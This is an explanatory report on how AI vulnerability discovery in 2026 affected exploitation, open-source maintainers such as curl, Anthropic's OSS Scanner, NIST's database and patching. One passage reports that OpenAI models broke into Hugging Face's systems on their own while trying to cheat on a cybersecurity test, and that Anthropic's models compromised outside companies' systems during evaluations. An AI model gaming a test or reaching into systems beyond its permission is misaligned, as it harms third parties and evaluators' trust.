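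Defenders therefore try to predict which flaws attackers will choose. CVSS scores help a little. Zero Day Clock found attacks within 90 days on 2.7% of Critical CVEs and 0.92% of High ones. But there are so many more High CVEs that a team that patched only Critical flaws would miss 61% of the flaws that were attacked.

Microsoft publishes a separate "exploitability index" that estimates how likely attackers are to develop a reliable exploit for a flaw. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos Preview could write working exploits for 13 of 14 known flaws that the index had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable cited this result to Krebs on Security and argues that the index is based on human attackers. He also pointed to a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that Microsoft first rated "less likely" to be exploited but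 that was on CISA's list of exploited flaws by 1 July.

Fourteen flaws are a small sample, and they show what a model can do when asked, not that attackers will do the same. Most flaws with a low rating may well stay unused. But the result undermines the practice of leaving them unpatched because an exploit would be too hard to write.

Microsoft's releases show that a large number of disclosed flaws can include very few that attackers were already using when the patches came out. Talos counted three such flaws in September's release and one among the 1,415 in October's. These counts cover only zero-days, not n-day attacks in the weeks after a release.

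### What happened to the flaws AI found

Garrity, writing for VulnCheck, credits 442 CVEs to Anthropic. Two of them (0.45%) had known attacks by 9 November, which he takes as a sign that the "danger narrative" around Project Glasswing doesn't match the evidence. In July he looked at a wider set of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, and 14 of those (1.3%) had known attacks.

The 0.45% shouldn't be compared with VulnCheck's 1.4%, which would imply about six exploited flaws out of 442, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws. About 200 of the 34,903 CVEs in Epoch AI's table for the first half of 2026, or 0.57%, had a known attack within 31 days, the window Garrity uses. At that rate, an ordinary batch of 442 recent CVEs would include two or three with a known attack, which is close to Anthropic's two.

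The low number of attacks could mean that these flaws matter little. Attackers mostly target website software and devices at the edge of a company's network, while much of Anthropic's search covers open-source libraries, where a flaw may be hard to reach from outside. Maintainers also rated many of the findings as less serious than the model did.

Alternatively, the flaws may have been serious, but defenders fixed them before attackers could use them. Under coordinated disclosure, a patch usually exists by the time a CVE appears, and a flaw that everyone has patched is useless to an attacker. Garrity partly accepts this explanation. In his July report, he describes AI discovery as a chance for defenders to fix flaws before attackers reach them, and judges that for now it helps defenders more.

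The count of exploited flaws can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because a harmless flaw and a dangerous one that users patched in time both show up as zero attacks. A better test would compare flaws found by people with flaws found by models, in the same product and with similar severity and patching speed. That would be difficult because CVE records often don't show whether a person or a model found the flaw.

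At least one vulnerability found by AI was very useful to attackers. Hacktron AI, a research agent, discovered CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which companies use to manage machines. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within a week. This happened in February, so Mythos was not involved. The attackers probably moved quickly more because of the product than because of how the flaw was found, since breaking into remote-access software gives them a way into a company's network.

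### Attackers with AI of their own

The 442 CVEs are also a weak test of Anthropic's warning, which was about attackers getting models like Mythos Preview. An attacker who found a flaw with such a model would exploit it without disclosing it, and the flaw would eventually appear among the zero-days. Zero-days have risen only modestly, from 8 a month to 11.

Investigators have found some cases of this kind. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it had found in an attacker's hands that it believed was developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit first. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November, Google and its subsidiary Mandiant described an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input. Both are single cases.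 AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter, and people still chose the targets in the documented cases.

Epoch AI also cites an incident as evidence that models can carry out real attacks. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models acted on their own and used previously unknown vulnerabilities. The incident shows that the ability exists outside benchmarks, but not how often attackers use AI, since no criminal was involved. Anthropic later reported that its models had also compromised outside companies' systems during evaluations, though it says they found and exploited no complex vulnerabilities.

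## Whether fixing and record-keeping kept up

Large vendors fixed far more flaws in 2026 than in earlier years, but many open-source projects couldn't keep pace with the reports they received. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. By then, the US government had also stopped trying to analyse every CVE in its vulnerability database. Patches protect only the users who install them, and nobody knows how quickly most users do.

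### Patches for the flaws Anthropic reported

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. On 22 May, the figures had been 97 of 1,596, or 6%. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws with no known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged also fell, from 91% in May to 71% in November.

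Anthropic describes patches as a "lagging indicator" because they take a long time to create. That explains part of the low figure, since more than two thirds of the reports went out after 22 May. But every report sent before then was over five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that early group, about 60% of the group would still have had no known patch. (The share could be lower if many of the 1,596 were duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its count.)

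The count also misses some patches. In May remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, Anthropic said that some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so it has to use Claude to search for those patches. It also acknowledged that Mythos Preview was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem", even at a fairly slow pace of reporting.

VulnCheck gets a much lower number, 217, by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic doesn't explain why the ledger differs from its own headline count. One likely reason is that Anthropic doesn't name the affected project in the ledger until the disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity has also credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic, and most of those probably came with a fix, so 217 looks too low.

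The 217 are 4% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported. Garrity instead compares them with all 37,966 candidate findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had not told them about most of the candidates.

The ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in November, mostly show that Anthropic's models reported the same bugs twice. He also takes the rise as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was holding them back, but Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If a finding repeats an issue somebody else already knew about, Anthropic labels it "withdrawn" instead. Only 419 entries had that label, some for other reasons.

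### How curl fell behind

The curl project shows how the extra reports affect a small team. In September 2025, its security team of seven handled three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). During one stretch in October 2026, the project received about ten a day, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That is roughly 20 times the earlier rate, and Stenberg spent most of that week sorting, answering and dismissing reports.

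Earlier that month, one serious report had led the project to move a release forward by a few weeks. The release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one that curl rated High. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two others with that rating since 2021. Most of the work was therefore on minor flaws.

The curl project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities. Under the CVE rules, if it declines to number a real vulnerability, the person who reported it can appeal and another organisation can assign the number. Stenberg (2026) explains this in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, which also announces a new reporting policy. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report Low and Medium flaws publicly on GitHub, and it keeps only High and Critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below High.

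The change doesn't reduce the work on each report, but it lets outsiders help with it. Researchers now run each new batch of curl fixes through AI models to look for anything the fixes missed, so Stenberg hopes outsiders will also find related mistakes before a release. But attackers can also read about minor flaws before curl has fixed them. Stenberg accepts this as unavoidable and writes that all the key maintainers feel overloaded.

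### OSS Scanner

Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its own bottleneck is human review of its findings. OSS Scanner, the service it launched on 8 October, skips that review. Projects that sign up get free scans by Anthropic's strongest models, and the reports go straight to the maintainers.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the scans work. After the first scan, maintainers receive a bundle of reports by email, each with steps to reproduce the flaw and sometimes a suggested patch. Later scans look for new flaws and old ones the first scan missed. Maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. An unreviewed finding has no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later validates the flaw. Projects can pause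 the reports or leave.

In an early test, penetration testers examined 97 findings rated High or Critical, from 48 projects. Anthropic said 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as human reports and sometimes better, especially when they included a working exploit.

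OSS Scanner removes the wait for Anthropic's reviewers by having maintainers do the reviewing instead. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service for those that can keep up with verified High and Critical reports. The service will therefore do little for the projects with the worst backlogs.

By that standard curl was an odd candidate, but one of its maintainers applied in late October. On 5 November the project received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 on GitHub over several days, and VulnCheck had seen 34 of them when it published its tally on 9 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), published on 18 November, gives curl's verdict on the full set.

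| Curl's verdict | VulnCheck, 9 November | Stenberg, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 6 | 5 |
| Not a vulnerability | 19 | 40 |
| Not yet decided | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 45 |

Curl's team apparently changed its mind about at least one of the six. Of the 40 rejected reports, 36 described real bugs with no effect on security, three didn't describe bugs, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

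Garrity thinks curl's response casts doubt on Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2%, but that depends on what counts as a true positive. Curl agreed that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described real problems, which is close to Anthropic's rate, but accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. That acceptance rate is below the average for reports curl received in 2026. Curl has also been raising its threshold for a Low vulnerability, so it would have accepted more of these reports a year earlier.

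The scanner rated 44 of the 45 findings Low and the other Medium, so it didn't exaggerate their severity much, but it wrongly labeled many harmless bugs as vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes many of the problems as theoretical, meaning that no user had run into them. The reports were also too long, and although a few of the suggested patches were almost right, people more often had to write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

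Another approach is to have someone other than the maintainers check the findings. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. A small team may be able to handle its share, about 16 or 17 reports per project, but GitHub and Microsoft had to pay for the filtering.

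Anthropic has also put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, according to the news site TNW (2026). The grants are partly for patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects. The credits pay for running a model, but maintainers still have to find time to review its output.

### What large vendors can do that small projects can't

Google's Chrome team has automated much of the sorting and fixing that curl's maintainers do by hand, and AI now drafts fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Google estimates that the automated sorting alone saves developers hundreds of hours a month, though it says this is hard to measure. Agents that write tests can save weeks more. Google is also automating release notes and the descriptions in CVE records so that publishing doesn't become the next bottleneck.

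Google is releasing fixes faster too. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as a developer adds it, but most fixes take weeks more to reach the version that ordinary users run. As well as moving to two-week milestones, Google is issuing security updates every week and has begun a trial of two a week. It says that sorting, fixing, testing and releasing takes one to two days. That presumably applies to severe flaws, because Google adds those fixes directly to the current version instead of waiting for the next one.

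Microsoft still releases fixes monthly for software that customers run themselves, but in May it warned them to expect more urgent fixes between releases. It updates its cloud services continuously, often without customers having to do anything. It has also expanded its staff's capacity to check vulnerability reports and uses AI to decide which to handle first.

Google fixed 1,072 flaws in versions 149 and 150 of a single product, Chrome. That is 70% more than the 629 patches Anthropic knows of across all 680 projects it had sent reports to. The comparison understates those projects' work because they also fixed flaws that other people found.

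Money is only part of the explanation. Google employs the people who know each part of Chrome, can assign them a fix, and controls the update system that delivers it. Fixing a flaw in a small library may depend on one volunteer who understands the code and has another job. A library's maintainers also can't see how other developers use it. Stenberg complains that AI models try endless combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use, and someone on the team has to work out whether each one matters.

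A CVE usually comes out with its fix, so a count of CVEs from 21 large organizations favors organizations that repair flaws quickly. Suppose a large vendor and a small project each learn of 100 serious flaws. If the vendor fixes 90 and the project fixes only 12, the rate for flaws Anthropic reported, the register gains 90 CVEs from the vendor and about 12 from the project. Most of the project's rise in discoveries would be missing from the register.

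Epoch AI's headline figure therefore probably reflects discoveries sooner and more fully than a count of small projects would. But it is a poor measure of whether software in general is getting fixed, because it leaves out most of the organisations where unfixed flaws are piling up. When those projects catch up, their CVEs will appear in later months, so the count across the whole register could keep rising after discoveries have slowed.

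Some of the 21 are open-source projects, and these are under pressure too. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* cites both the growing volume of AI-generated reports and a set of Mythos-based scans as reasons for starting the foundation's own scanning programme. Outside researchers ran those scans on two Apache projects, and the foundation found the results specific and well reasoned. A donation from Anthropic pays for the programme, so Apache has help that most projects lack.

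### NIST stops analysing every CVE

A new CVE record often lacks details that defenders need, such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. The US standards agency NIST has traditionally added these in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Companies use the list to check whether they run any vulnerable products.

On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer do this for every CVE. It made four changes:

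- It adds details promptly only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, which favour flaws that could have widespread effects. The rest still appear in the database, with the label "Lowest Priority".
- It no longer routinely gives its own severity score to a CVE that already has one from the CNA.
- It re-analyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects the details it had added.
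- It moved its backlog of CVEs from before 1 March into a "Not Scheduled" category.

Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular CVE. NIST had always prioritised flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, so the backlog contained none of those.

NIST's announcement came eight days after Anthropic's, but Mythos wasn't the cause, since NIST's backlog dates from early 2024. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

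The later surge would have overwhelmed the old system anyway. NIST analysed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, or about 3,500 a month. CNAs published 17,223 in November 2026. At its 2025 pace, NIST could have analysed about a fifth of them.

None of this directly affects Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch AI doesn't use NIST's scores. A CVE that only NIST had scored was already "Unknown" in Epoch AI's data before April, so NIST's decision can't have caused a jump or a drop in those figures.

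However, the scoring that Epoch AI does rely on seems to have slowed. In its 5 December table, 3.5% of June's CVEs had no score, compared with 9% of September's. November's share was also 9%, perhaps only because those records were new, but September's had been public for at least two months. The autumn counts of serious vulnerabilities are therefore probably a little low.

The gaps in NVD data hurt defenders more than researchers. If a CNA gives a flaw a low score, NIST no longer routinely adds its own. A flaw with no searchable product list may not show up when a company scans its systems for known vulnerabilities. Large companies can draw on several sources of data, as Google does for Chrome, but a small company that depends on the NVD may not realise that data is missing.

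### Choosing what to patch, and installing it

Anthropic warns that it counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, which users may not have installed. Many flaws are in libraries that other products contain, which adds another delay. Chrome and its related projects depend on more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. When a library's maintainers fix a flaw, Chrome's users remain exposed until Google adopts the new version and ships it. Google is starting to automate those updates, but other products may take much longer.

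Chrome's users don't have to choose between fixes, because one update installs all of them. They do have to restart the browser, and Google says that the wait for a restart can contribute significantly to the risk of attack. A simple calculation shows why faster releases help only so much. If Google releases updates every $R$ days and a user restarts every $U$ days, a finished fix takes on average about

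$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{R}{2} + \frac{U}{2}$$

to take effect. For someone who restarts every 14 days, moving from one update a week to two cuts the average wait from 10.5 days to 8.75, or by 17%. Restarting every week instead would cut it by a third, even with no change to Google's schedule.

Google is therefore trying to make restarts rarer or less annoying. On Macs, Chrome 150 restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also working on "dynamic patching", which replaces parts of the running browser one at a time. It recommends that companies use a setting that first reminds employees to restart and eventually forces them to.

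Companies with thousands of machines and many products have to decide what to patch first. Microsoft advises them to "triage by exposure and impact, not raw count". For example, a High flaw on a server anyone on the internet can reach may be more urgent than a Critical one on a machine only a few employees can use. Microsoft also recommends looking beyond CVSS to whether exploit code is public, whether attackers are already using the flaw, and how Microsoft's exploitability index rates it. The first two are now safer guides than the index, because Mythos Preview did well in tests on flaws that the index had rated unlikely or less likely to be exploited.

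US federal agencies must also prioritise vulnerabilities by risk under a CISA directive (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). AI models' severity ratings for their own findings are less useful for this because maintainers often lower them. Help Net Security points out that a team following the model's ratings would put some less serious flaws first.

Neither Microsoft's nor Google's advice includes figures on how quickly people install updates. Without those figures, nobody can tell how much of the year's record output of patches has been installed.

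### Progress or a growing backlog

Google argues that "an increase in bugs found and fixed is not a sign of failure", because each fix leaves attackers with one fewer way in. VulnCheck sees a widening gap between discovery and repair. Both companies have something to gain from their view. Google is defending the record number of flaws found in its browser, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which is worth more to customers who have too many flaws to fix and need help choosing which ones to fix.

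Google and VulnCheck are also describing different software. Google's argument is sound for Chrome, where most of the flaws it counts already have fixes, and VulnCheck's is sound for the open-source projects that Anthropic scans. Google adds that its fixes must reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes is probably too low, but Anthropic's own numbers show the same gap, with about 3,000 more reported flaws awaiting a known patch in November than in May.

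Most of those flaws are still secret, which limits the harm for now. Once Anthropic begins publishing overdue ones in January 2027, attackers will be able to read about flaws that have no patch.
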